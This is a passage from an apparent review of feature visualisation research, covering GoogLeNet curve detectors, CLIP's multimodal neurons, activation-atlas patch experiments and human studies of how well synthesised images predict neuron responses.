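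The strong responses formed a triangle when plotted against orientation and curvature, because a unit responds strongly over a wider range of rotations when a curve is tighter. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through $L/r$ radians. An arc 60 pixels long therefore turns through about 57 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 14 degrees if its radius is 240. The tighter arc contains more directions, so some part of it is more likely to match the direction that activates the unit most.

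The units also respond partly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, so they might respond to any shape with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with sharp angles, each made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line lay along its preferred curve, and it responded most when the whole angle came closest to that curve. When they rounded the corner in stages, the unit responded more strongly to each rounder version. The tests couldn't cover every possible shape, but they make it much less likely that the units respond to orientation alone.

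The drawings also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Someone who had seen only the synthesised images would reasonably have expected the response to change smoothly.

### From the weights to a hand-built replacement

A unit's weights show how it produces its response. The curve detectors in mixed3b receive much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a, through 5-by-5 grids of weights. When two such units prefer similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later unit therefore detects short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative at the same points. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything else makes the curve detectors fire, although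 they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. In the following layer, units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as one would expect.

Reading the weights depends on knowing what the earlier units detect. Olah (2020) explains in the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that his team often uses synthesised images as names for units, much as a programmer names variables. If they misunderstood an earlier unit because of its image, they would misread the weights too. This risk is smaller for the curve detectors because Cammarata and colleagues had also measured how the mixed3a units respond to different orientations.

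As a final check, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built the curve detectors by hand. They wrote a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers according to their account of the algorithm, without copying the trained values. They report in *Curve Circuits* that the hand-built neurons respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. The evidence that GoogLeNet uses something like it comes from the network's trained weights.

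Olah and colleagues still don't rule out that the units occasionally fire for some other kind of image. Combing also remains unexplained. It might reflect wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, or be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors. Researchers would probably have missed this question using other methods, because they wouldn't have thought to add perpendicular lines to a drawn test curve without first seeing them in the synthesised images.

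Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and the later tests support this. But they chose these units partly because artificial curves are easy to draw and the units are only a few layers from the input. The next layer, mixed4a, was harder to understand. Its unit 406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles, until photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant.

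A researcher might have guessed in advance that the network would detect curves, but nobody on the team had anticipated its units that respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth areas on the other. These units probably help find the edges of objects against blurred backgrounds. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, the researchers drew patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio of high to low frequency, and each unit preferred a limited range of orientations. Together, the units covered all orientations, as the curve detectors did.

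### Dumbbells with arms attached

The best-known finding about a class unit is older and was checked much less. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) synthesised images for several categories, using a prior that made neighbouring pixels similar. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms holding them. The researchers concluded that the network had failed to separate the object from the person lifting it, and suggested that it had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm.

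They report no test of either idea. A prior that only favours similar neighbouring pixels wouldn't produce arms by itself, so the pictures are reasonable evidence that arms raise the "dumbbell" score. They don't show that the network would fail on a dumbbell lying on the floor, since an arm could help without being necessary. Researchers could test this by erasing the arms from photographs and measuring how far the score drops, or by showing the network arms with no dumbbell. Testing the explanation about the training data would require counting the training photographs in which no arm appears.

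### CLIP's units for ideas

CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports that some of its units respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, to an image of the word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man in costume or in drawings.

According to the article's credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh first noticed the Spider-Man unit among natural exemplars. Synthesised images then provided a second line of evidence, as Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* also describes. Goh and colleagues developed a version of image synthesis that steers the optimiser towards one kind of content at a time, such as faces, logos or text. Letters are expected in a picture steered towards text, but the word they spell is informative. For some groups of units,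 the team also labelled more than 1,500 images by hand to see what appeared at each level of activation.

If a unit responds to both an object and related text, writing on a photograph might fool the network. OpenAI's announcement of the findings describes a "finance" unit in CLIP that responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". If that response affects CLIP's final answer, adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog should push the answer towards "piggy bank". A test confirmed this, and handwritten words on paper often fooled CLIP in ordinary photographs too.

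The result confirms that text can stand in for objects in CLIP's decisions, as the units had suggested. It is less conclusive about the finance unit, because dollar signs must also affect many other units. The synthesised images were also not the only source of the prediction. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the written attacks after the team discovered that it was using text to classify images.

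The method also missed things that CLIP evidently knows. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise a photograph as San Francisco, and sometimes name the neighbourhood. They couldn't find a San Francisco unit, or break the ability down into units for ideas such as "California" and "city". They believe the information is spread over several units in a more complicated way. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* adds that multimodal units exist in every size of CLIP, but that feature visualisation was hard to get working on the largest models, for unclear reasons, so most of the analysis concerns a mid-sized one.

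### Confusions suggested by an activation atlas

The activation atlas comes closest to a test of whether pictures help people predict what a network will do. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of a whole layer of GoogLeNet rather than one unit at a time. They ran one million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the activations of every channel at one random position in each. Every record is a list of numbers, 512 of them in some layers. A program arranged the million lists on a flat map so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell. It then synthesised an image for each average by maximising

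$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n\theta,$$

where $v$ is the cell's average, $h$ is the list of activations that the picture produces, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The cosine favours pictures that excite the channels in the right proportions, where the plain product $h \cdot v$ could grow large just because a few channels fire very strongly.

The researchers also estimated how much each cell supports each category, using the gradient of the category's score. They plotted the difference between two categories to see which pictures distinguished them. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching of a baseball. They predicted that adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale would make the network classify it as a shark. A small baseball had this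 effect, and a larger one changed the classification to "baseball".

Two other comparisons led to similar edits. When "scuba diver" was compared with "snorkel", the "scuba diver" side showed a round, shiny piece of metal that also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The researchers concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. When "wok" was compared with "frying pan", noodles appeared on the "wok" side. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the original score less than the other edits had, which fits the noodles' position nearer the middle of the plot.

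Carter and colleagues then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the relevant category. The network's answer changed to the predicted category in about 40% of photographs, far more often than chance would produce with 1,000 possible answers. The rate rose to about 50% when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. They also compared each patch with one of random noise, in case it worked only by covering the original object.

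It is harder to say how much the synthesised images contributed, because the numerical estimates had also linked the shark detector to balls, with "baseball" at the top of the list. Someone reading only these category names might have thought of the same patch. Measuring the images' contribution would require giving some people the atlas with its pictures and others the same atlas without them, then comparing their predictions.

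### The suggestions that came to nothing

Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison between categories reveals a usable patch, and that some pictures in the atlas have no effect when pasted into a photograph. They don't say how many comparisons they looked at before choosing these examples. Ten successful patches would be much more impressive out of twelve attempts than out of several hundred.

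The cases here are all published successes, and no one has counted the synthesised images that suggested something false, so we can't calculate how often a reading of a picture is right. Olah said in his 2020 talk that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in GoogLeNet "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. Understanding a unit takes time, and the team may not have reached many of the other 7,000, so they aren't all failures. The figure also reflects the team's own judgement and draws on several techniques, so it isn't a success rate for the pictures.

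Occasionally another method gives a different answer. Network Dissection automatically labels units by comparing their responses with the objects and textures people have marked in photographs. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes units in layer mixed3b that its authors interpret as curve or eye detectors, but that Network Dissection links weakly to whole objects. Unit 372 correlates best with cats, while the authors think it detects whiskers pointing left. Their reading is plausible for such an early layer, and whiskers would correlate with cats, but their preference for it doesn't settle the question. Testing the unit on drawn whiskers without a cat could, as drawn curves did for unit 379. Controlled experiments with human participants also avoid the problem of selection, because they count wrong answers as well as right ones.

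### Checking features that aren't single units

Some of what a network has learned has no dedicated unit, such as San Francisco in CLIP. Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network designed to undo such mixing. It learns to express each set of activations in a layer as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a weighted combination of units, so feature synthesis can make a picture of it much as it does for a single unit.

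Researchers can also use the tests developed for the curve detectors on features found by sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the same network and measured how both the new features and the original units respond to drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. When a feature passes, the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a synthesised image.

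The author also found a problem with checking older results. The Lucent library's copy of the network differs slightly from the original in one type of layer, and these small differences significantly changed the network's behaviour. A picture made with the uncorrected copy may therefore come from a slightly different network than the published curve detectors.

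## Can people tell from a synthesised image what will excite a neuron?

Borowski and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, were the first to measure how well people can predict the responses of inner units. They used channels from GoogLeNet and intended the natural exemplars only as a simple baseline. To their surprise, these photographs helped people more than the synthesised images did.

### One trial, step by step

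The participant sits in a darkened room, 60 cm from a screen. Nine reference images on one side of the screen strongly excite one unit, and nine on the other side push its activation as low as possible. Between them are two query images, both ordinary photographs, one of which strongly excites the unit while the other produces a very low activation. The participant picks the photograph that excites the unit by clicking a number next to it, which also records their confidence: 1 for "not confident", 2 for "somewhat confident" or 3 for "very confident". There is no time limit. After the click, the screen shows the right answer so that participants can learn from their mistakes.

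The experimenter gave a simpler explanation to people who knew nothing about neural networks, telling them that the reference images were a computer program's "favorite images" and asking which of the two photographs would be another favourite.

In the first study, ten participants each judged 45 units under three conditions: with synthesised references, with natural exemplars, and with no references. The experimenters made the synthesised images with the Lucid software and the settings of Olah and colleagues, including the diversity term. To find photographs, they ranked the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set by how strongly each excited the unit, and used only images from the top 200 and the bottom 200. They chose these extremes to measure the best performance the references could support.

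Some trials tested whether participants were paying attention by including an exact copy of a reference image among the query images, which made the answer obvious. Participants in the first study got only 2 of 180 such trials wrong, so carelessness can't explain many of their other mistakes.

### Better than guessing, worse than photographs

Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised references and in 92% with natural exemplars. Without any references they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the improvement it brings:

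$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

By this definition, the synthesised images had a utility of roughly 30 percentage points and the photographs roughly 40. The synthesised images clearly helped, but people who used them made more than twice as many mistakes as people who used photographs.

A score on a two-way choice looks more impressive than it is, because guessing alone gives 50%. Suppose that a participant knows the answer in a share $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is

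$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1.$$

A score of 82% then corresponds to knowing the answer 64% of the time. This conversion is rough, because real participants also have hunches that fall between knowing and guessing, but it makes the differences between conditions easier to judge.

The second study had 23 participants and 80 units, and varied how many references people saw. The table gives the scores for three of the conditions, with the value of $k$ in brackets.

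| References shown | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First study: nine high, nine low | 82% (64%) | 92% (84%) |
| Second study: nine high, nine low | 72% (44%) | 91% (82%) |
| Second study: one high | 65% (30%) | 73% (46%) |

The first two rows describe the same type of trial. The score for photographs hardly changed between the studies, but the score for synthesised images fell by ten points. Borowski and colleagues treat the second study as a replication, and it did reproduce the ranking, but they don't explain the fall. The first study, unlike the second, included nine units hand-picked for being easy to interpret, but that can't account for the whole fall. Even if participants had judged those nine perfectly, they would still have scored 77.5% on the other 36. People usually see the 82% figure because it is in the paper's abstract, but there is as much reason to treat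 72% as the typical result.

The bottom row matters most to readers of articles on feature visualisation, which often show a single picture per unit. Participants who saw just one synthesised image did only modestly better than guessing. Adding more images, or images that the unit responds to least, improved scores for both synthesised images and photographs, but more for photographs.

The low references also make it easier to choose by elimination, a shortcut that Colin and colleagues later objected to. A few participants said they had used it, so some correct answers may show only that people knew what a unit doesn't respond to.

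People also found photographs easier to use. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthesised images, and were more often very confident. A few described the synthesised images as exhausting to understand.

### Experts, hand-picked units and difficult cases

The second study found no significant difference in performance between 13 lay people and 10 participants who knew about convolutional networks, most of whom also knew about feature visualisation ($p = 0.44$). Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better. Practice in reading synthesised images may still help, since such a small comparison could miss a modest advantage. The study also measured quick judgements about unfamiliar units, whereas the researchers who studied the curve detectors spent months on ten units and had many other tools.

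Published pictures may also give too favourable an impression if authors choose the clearest ones. In the first study, people did slightly better on the hand-picked units than on the 36 random ones. The difference was not significant for synthesised images ($p = 0.18$) or photographs ($p = 0.59$) separately, but it was when Borowski and colleagues analysed both kinds of reference together ($p = 0.035$). Selection therefore probably has a small effect, but not one large enough to make the published examples seriously unrepresentative, at least for this task.

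Differences between individual units were larger. For some units, everyone answered correctly whichever references they saw, and these units tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. For one unit in layer mixed4d, only four of ten participants chose correctly with synthesised images, but nine did with photographs. These counts were reversed for a unit in layer mixed5b. If every unit had a 92% chance of a correct answer from photographs, at least one of the 45 units would get four or fewer correct answers in only about one study in 500. The photographs therefore seem to have been unusually unhelpful for the mixed5b unit. Borowski and colleagues think the photographs were too varied for people to see what they had in common.

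Before the trials, participants also rated, on a scale from −100 to +100, how well the synthesised images for three units explained photographs that excited the same units. The average was close to neutral and individual ratings varied widely, even though Olah and colleagues had hand-picked all three units. After the second study, the ratings had improved significantly for only one of the three.

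The task may be difficult partly because the synthesised images excited their units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimiser as soon as an image reached the activation of a photograph, but this produced pale images with hardly any recognisable features. This method therefore produced readable images only at activations far above those of any photograph in the dataset.

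### Do the results hold for other networks?

The results of one small laboratory study of GoogLeNet, a network from 2014, might not apply to newer networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task online with nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Three were versions of ResNet-50: the ordinary one, one trained on 400 million captioned images, and one trained to resist adversarial examples. The others were WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and two vision transformers.

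For each network, the experimenters chose 84 units by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it. Participants recruited through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged 40 units after some practice trials. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks. They discarded answers from people who, for example, failed the obvious trials or finished implausibly fast. Thirty people judged each unit, compared with ten in the first study of GoogLeNet.

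With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. People scored lower with synthesised images on all seven networks tested with them. In a chart in a later paper from the same group, the average scores for synthesised images range from roughly 55% to 75%. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet with either kind of reference. With synthesised images, scores tended to be lower for networks that were better classifiers, although seven networks are too few to establish a trend.

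The synthesis method could explain part of that decline. Researchers had spent years adjusting it to make good pictures of GoogLeNet, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that the old settings worked poorly on other networks. They let the optimiser run for at least 2,500 steps, until its progress levelled off, and for each unit they chose the strongest diversity term at which the images still excited the unit at least as much as every photograph in the dataset. This applied the same rule to every network, but it may have made the pictures harder to read, since Olah and colleagues had warned that the diversity term can introduce features unrelated to the unit. The experiment had no condition with a weaker diversity term, so nobody knows how much this affected the scores.

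The adversarially robust ResNet-50 was the clearest exception to the low scores. People understood its synthesised images significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, and better than those of every other network except GoogLeNet. Both versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the improvement must come from the robust one's training. The researchers had expected an improvement because synthesised images from robust networks tend to be less noisy.

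This suggests that unreadable noise is one reason synthesised images don't help people more. Robust training doesn't solve the problem for someone who needs to understand an ordinary network, because it produces a different network with different units. Even for the robust network, photographs were still far more helpful than synthesised images, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the two vision transformers with photographs only, because their procedure for synthesising images did not produce coherent ones for these networks. An existing method did produce intelligible images for transformers, but one of its steps added large amounts of noise to the picture. The researchers thought this turned the procedure into a random search for images that happen to excite the unit. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible. The scores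 for synthesised images therefore apply only to convolutional networks.

These results also apply only to one family of synthesis methods. Both experiments used versions of Olah and colleagues' method, which relies on the Fourier parameterisation. Neither included CPPN images, whose clean outlines and lack of fine detail might lead to different scores. Researchers have run separate user studies of later methods.

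### Confidence and mistakes

An image that makes people confident in a wrong answer does more harm than one that leaves them unsure, because people who are unsure will look for other evidence. In an appendix, Borowski and colleagues plotted the confidence ratings for wrong answers but drew no conclusion from them, so the 2023 experiment is better evidence.

People's confidence was a useful sign of accuracy with photographs, but rarely with synthesised images. Zimmermann and colleagues found that, with photographs, people were right more often when they gave the highest confidence rating than when they gave the lowest, for almost all the networks. With synthesised images, this was true for two networks at most.

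Carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason that crowdworkers' confidence ratings were uninformative with synthesised images, because workers recruited in the same way gave informative ratings when they had photographs. More likely, people saw something recognisable in a synthesised image and matched it to one of the photographs, but could not tell whether the resemblance was relevant to the unit. This fits Leavitt and Morcos's warning that a feeling of understanding is not evidence of understanding.

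People were less confident with synthesised images than with photographs for every network tested, so they had some sense that the task was harder. But this general caution didn't help them identify which of their answers to doubt. A researcher who studies hundreds of units and keeps only the interpretations that feel certain would therefore filter out few of the wrong ones.

### Less extreme photographs

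The results above concern the easiest version of the task. In the 2023 experiment, the strongly exciting query image normally came from about the top 200 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. A unit rarely responds that strongly, so understanding what it contributes to ordinary decisions also requires predicting its response to ordinary photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues therefore made the task harder for two networks, the ordinary ResNet-50 and the one trained on captioned images. They kept the same references but took the query images from less extreme positions in the ranking. At the first step, the exciting photograph came from the 99th percentile. About 12,800 photographs in the training set excite the unit more, and the other 99% excite it less.

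This brought the score for synthesised images down almost to chance. $k$ fell close to zero, meaning that people could hardly ever tell a photograph near the top of the unit's range from one near the bottom. Scores with photographs as references also dropped sharply at the 99th percentile, and they kept falling when the researchers moved to the 95th and 85th. The researchers used only photographs as references at those two levels, because the scores for synthesised images could hardly fall further. People did not reliably do well in the harder tasks on the units they had judged well in the easy one.

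The harder task would be unfair if different things excited a unit strongly and moderately. For example, a unit might respond most strongly to dog faces and a little less strongly to car wheels. The references would then show dogs, the query image might show a wheel, and nobody could be expected to connect the two. To check for this, Zimmermann and colleagues looked at how activations were distributed for 15 GoogLeNet units. Each distribution had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top, so they concluded that moderate and extreme photographs probably excite a unit for similar reasons.

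That check doesn't rule out the objection for polysemantic units. If dogs and wheels excite a unit over wide, overlapping ranges, the combined distribution can still be smooth and have one peak. Also, the check used GoogLeNet, while the harder trials used the two ResNets.

Even so, a synthesised image of the extreme is a poor guide to a unit that responds to one thing at the extreme and to another just below it. The diversity term should have helped, and the researchers had set it as high as they could. The result also supports the mathematical doubt that Zimmermann's group raised in 2021, that someone can know where a function peaks and still know little about how it behaves elsewhere.

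### Does the task favour photographs?

The query images are always photographs, which resemble other photographs in lighting, colour and composition. In these experiments, the natural exemplars also came from the same end of the same ranking as the correct answer. They may therefore have had an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the unit.

Research on automatic scoring gives some idea of how far resemblance alone can take a participant. Klindt, Zimmermann and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced a program that performs the same task in place of people. A fuller account followed the same year from Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. The program has no information about the unit beyond the images in the trial. It uses an existing model of human similarity judgements,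 called DreamSim, to compute the average similarity $s(q, E)$ between a query image $q$ and a set of references $E$. For each query image it then calculates how much closer the image is to the high references $E^+$ than to the low references $E^-$:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q, E^+) - s(q, E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the photograph that excites the unit and $q^-$ the one that doesn't, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

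$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant that the researchers fitted to a small sample of the human scores. A unit's final score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

With photographs as references, these scores correlated at 0.80 with the human scores for individual units. The researchers estimate that even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82, because 30 responses per unit leave some random error. They also had 236 new participants judge the units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that the program rated easiest and hardest. The participants did best on the units rated easiest and worst on those rated hardest.

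Most of this research used only photographs, both in the tests with new participants and when the program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. In an appendix on synthesised images, Zimmermann and colleagues compare the program's average score for each network with the human averages from 2023 and find a correlation of 0.95. This result is based on a handful of averages and adds no new human data, but it suggests that people's success with synthesised images also depends largely on how much the images look like the right photograph.

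This supports the objection. If visual resemblance determines most of the score, an image that isolated the cause of a unit's response but looked nothing like a photograph would score badly. The program also scored above chance on an untrained network with random weights, apparently because its units responded to colour. A good score on this task can therefore reflect something as simple as a unit responding to blue pictures, and needn't involve anything the network has learned.

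Borowski and colleagues anticipated the complaint about photographic queries. They argue that natural images are the right ones to test because people mainly want explanations of how a network handles them. They add that if synthesised images isolate what a unit responds to, as supporters claim, they should help people with photographs too.

This reply is a good one if the aim is to predict responses to photographs, because the resemblance between the references and the query images is then a real advantage rather than a flaw in the test. It is less convincing as a verdict on synthesised images in general. A fairer comparison would also include query images that aren't photographs, such as the drawn curves that Cammarata and colleagues used, or photographs with an object added or removed. The objection also doesn't explain the near-chance scores at the 99th percentile, which are low even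 without the comparison with photographs.

In both experiments, people used either synthesised images or photographs, whereas Olah and colleagues recommend looking at both together. The results can therefore help a researcher choose between them when only one is available. More often, a researcher already has the top photographs, and the experiments didn't test whether the synthesised image would then add anything. The unit in mixed5b that people understood better from synthesised images suggests that it sometimes would.

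Another limitation is that participants can choose correctly by making the mistake that synthesised images are supposed to prevent. For unit 379, the curve detector with many clocks among its top photographs, a trial might show nine clocks as references and a tenth as the correct answer. A participant who concluded that the unit detects clocks would choose correctly. A participant who saw the synthesised image, which shows a curve and no clock, would understand the unit better but perhaps answer more slowly and with less certainty. Zimmermann's group addressed this problem in 2021 with the experiment in which they covered parts of photographs.

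## Do synthesised images show which part of a picture drives a neuron?

A photograph of a clock should excite unit 379 whether the unit detects clocks or curves, but covering parts of the photograph should have different effects in the two cases. If the unit detects curves, covering the part of the rim with the right orientation should lower the activation a lot, and covering the hands and numerals should hardly matter. If it detects clocks, covering the hands and numerals should matter too.

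Zimmermann and colleagues built their 2021 experiment on this reasoning. If synthesised images separate causes from correlates, as supporters claim, people who have seen them should be better than people who have seen photographs at predicting how covering part of a picture affects a neuron. The idea came from reviewers and other readers of the group's 2020 study, including Chris Olah, whom the group thanks on its project page.

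### One photograph, two patches

Each trial begins with a photograph that excites a GoogLeNet unit more than almost any other in a set of about 600,000. A program covers a square of 90 by 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath, and tries the square in every possible position. If $m_p(x)$ is photograph $x$ with the patch at position $p$, the program keeps the two copies given by

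$$p_{\text{low}} = \arg\min_p a(m_p(x)), \qquad p_{\text{high}} = \arg\max_p a(m_p(x)).$$

The participant sees the original photograph and both copies, and tries to pick the copy that excites the unit more. The correct copy has the patch at $p_{\text{high}}$, where it hides the least of what the unit responds to. Both copies come from the same photograph, so references can hardly help just by matching one copy better than the other in lighting or composition, as they could in the earlier prediction task.

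The five groups of participants differed in the reference images they saw. The first group saw nine synthesised images, made with Olah and colleagues' method and its diversity term. The second saw nine natural exemplars. The third saw five exemplars and four synthesised images, since researchers usually look at both. The fourth saw exemplars that were blurred except inside one square, placed where it kept the activation highest, which showed people directly which part was important. The fifth saw no references.

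The experiment tested 18 units in GoogLeNet, two from each of nine layers, picked at random from two of the parallel branches that make up each layer. The analysis used 250 of the 323 crowdworkers, 50 for each kind of reference. All 250 had passed five checks, such as getting at least two of three obvious trials right. Each worker judged every unit once. Roland Zimmermann and Judy Borowski, who led the study, also answered all the trials as experts.

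### The same small gain from every kind of reference

| References shown | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred exemplars | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

The table follows the body of the paper, which gives 67% for crowdworkers with synthesised images, whereas the published abstract gives 68%.

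Synthesised images helped, but no more than the alternatives. The group without references scored significantly lower than each of the others, and the other four did not differ significantly from one another. By the rough conversion $k = 2p - 1$, people knew the answer in 20% of trials without references and in 34% with synthesised images. The gain in accuracy was seven percentage points, much smaller than the gain of roughly 30 in the first study of the earlier task.

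The paper's margins of two standard errors are 4 points for synthesised images and 3 points for photographs. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 3^2} = 5$ points. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for synthesised images on this task, but it could have missed a true difference of a few points in either direction.

Noisy answers from crowdworkers don't explain the lack of a difference. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier prediction task on the same platform with 260 people and nine units, as reported in an appendix. Participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthesised images, so crowdworkers' answers were reliable enough to reveal a difference. Photographs may have shown no advantage in the occlusion task because resemblance no longer helped, or because the task was too coarse to detect one.

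Later papers sometimes conflate the two results. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) cites the 2021 paper among studies that found synthesised images consistently less interpretable than photographs. That is true of the repeated prediction task in the appendix, but in the occlusion experiment synthesised images and photographs performed equally well.

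Even the seven-point gain may not come entirely from the pictures. Crowdworkers with references had to get all four trials in a practice block right, with feedback, before they could start. The group without references had no such requirement, because their practice trials had no obvious answer. Some of the gain could come from practice, or from excluding people who found the task hard. The experts' scores make this less worrying, since the same two people gained seven points from synthesised images.

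The experts scored between one and six points higher than the crowdworkers, depending on the references. Zimmermann and colleagues treat the experts' scores as an upper limit for people, because the experts had designed the task and were certainly trying. The experts did best with photographs rather than synthesised images. But there were only two experts, and they saw the same query images again with each new kind of reference.

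### How much the photograph gives away

People who saw no explanation at all still scored 60%, because some parts of a photograph are more likely to matter than others. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how far simple rules could go without any information about the unit:

- Keeping the centre of the photograph visible gives the right answer 49% of the time, no better than guessing.
- Keeping the part that people are most likely to look at visible, as predicted by a computer model of eye movements, gives 61%.
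- Covering the part with the least contrast, such as blue sky, gives 63%.
- Keeping the main object visible also gives 63%.

For the last rule, three of the researchers judged which patch hid less of the most prominent object. In 58 of the 180 trials they could not settle on one, often because the photograph had no clear main object, and random choices filled the gaps. The 63% is the average of the three researchers' individual scores. Their majority vote scored 70%, higher than any group of crowdworkers. Pooling three judgements removes some careless errors, so 63% is the fairer figure to compare with individual participants' scores. Still, a person who ignored the references and always chose the patch that hid less of the main object would have done nearly as well as one who studied nine synthesised images.

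Colin and colleagues found a similar problem in the earlier prediction task. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which show almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have been guessing, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. A score on either task therefore means little unless we know how well people do without a useful explanation.

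The pattern of agreement suggests how participants were choosing. Zimmermann and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of trials in which two people agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With two equally likely answers $p_e$ is about 0.5, so $p_o = (1 + \kappa)/2$. Pairs of people who saw photographs had an average kappa of 0.33, which means that they agreed in about 67% of trials. Pairs who saw synthesised images had a kappa of only 0.14, or agreement in 57%.

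Two people who are each right 67% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree in $0.67^2 + 0.33^2 \approx 56\%$ of trials. People who studied the same synthesised images agreed almost exactly this often, so they shared little beyond their right answers and probably took different information from the images. People who saw photographs tended to make the same mistakes. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people draw on the same information in photographs because photographs are more familiar.

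Agreement alone doesn't show that people chose well, however. The choices of people who saw photographs matched the eye-movement rule ($\kappa = 0.40$) better than they matched each other's. The match was weaker for people who saw synthesised images ($\kappa = 0.27$). Those images may have made people less likely to protect whatever catches the eye, although the margins of error are wide. If so, their choices were still no more accurate on average than those of people who kept the habit.

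### An easy unit and a hard one

People's performance varied widely between units, which the averages don't show. They did well on unit 743 in the late layer mixed5a. Its synthesised images and exemplars, though varied, seem to share a yellow-and-black pattern that is also easy to see in the query photographs. A participant only has to notice the pattern and choose the copy in which the patch leaves it visible.

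Unit 430 in the early layer mixed3b was the only unit on which people did clearly worse than chance. Neither the references nor the query photographs make it clear what the unit responds to. If people had only been confused, they would have scored near 50%, so they must have shared a wrong expectation. Perhaps they chose the version that left the main object visible, while the unit responded to something in the background.

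For most units, all five groups scored fairly similarly, including the group without references. A high score on an easy unit is therefore poor evidence that the references explained it, since the photograph may have been easy to judge without them.

Difficulty also depended on how much the choice of patch mattered to the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated the difference in activation between the two copies relative to the original photograph,

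$$d = \frac{a(m_{p_{\text{high}}}(x)) - a(m_{p_{\text{low}}}(x))}{a(x)},$$

and found that people tended to do better when $d$ was larger. The tendency was moderate in the pooling branch, with a rank correlation of about 0.49, and weaker in the other. The patch covers about 16% of a 224-by-224 image. If a unit responds to a texture that fills the whole photograph, the patch removes roughly 16% of the response wherever it goes, and the two copies barely differ. If the response comes from one small object, one copy loses nearly all of it and the other almost none.

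Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked people to click on the place where a feature is active. People located features more accurately in models whose features respond to small regions, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across only six vision transformers. Clicking is more precise than choosing between two large squares, but a click on a spot of average activation counts as chance performance, so someone who always clicks on the main object could still score well.

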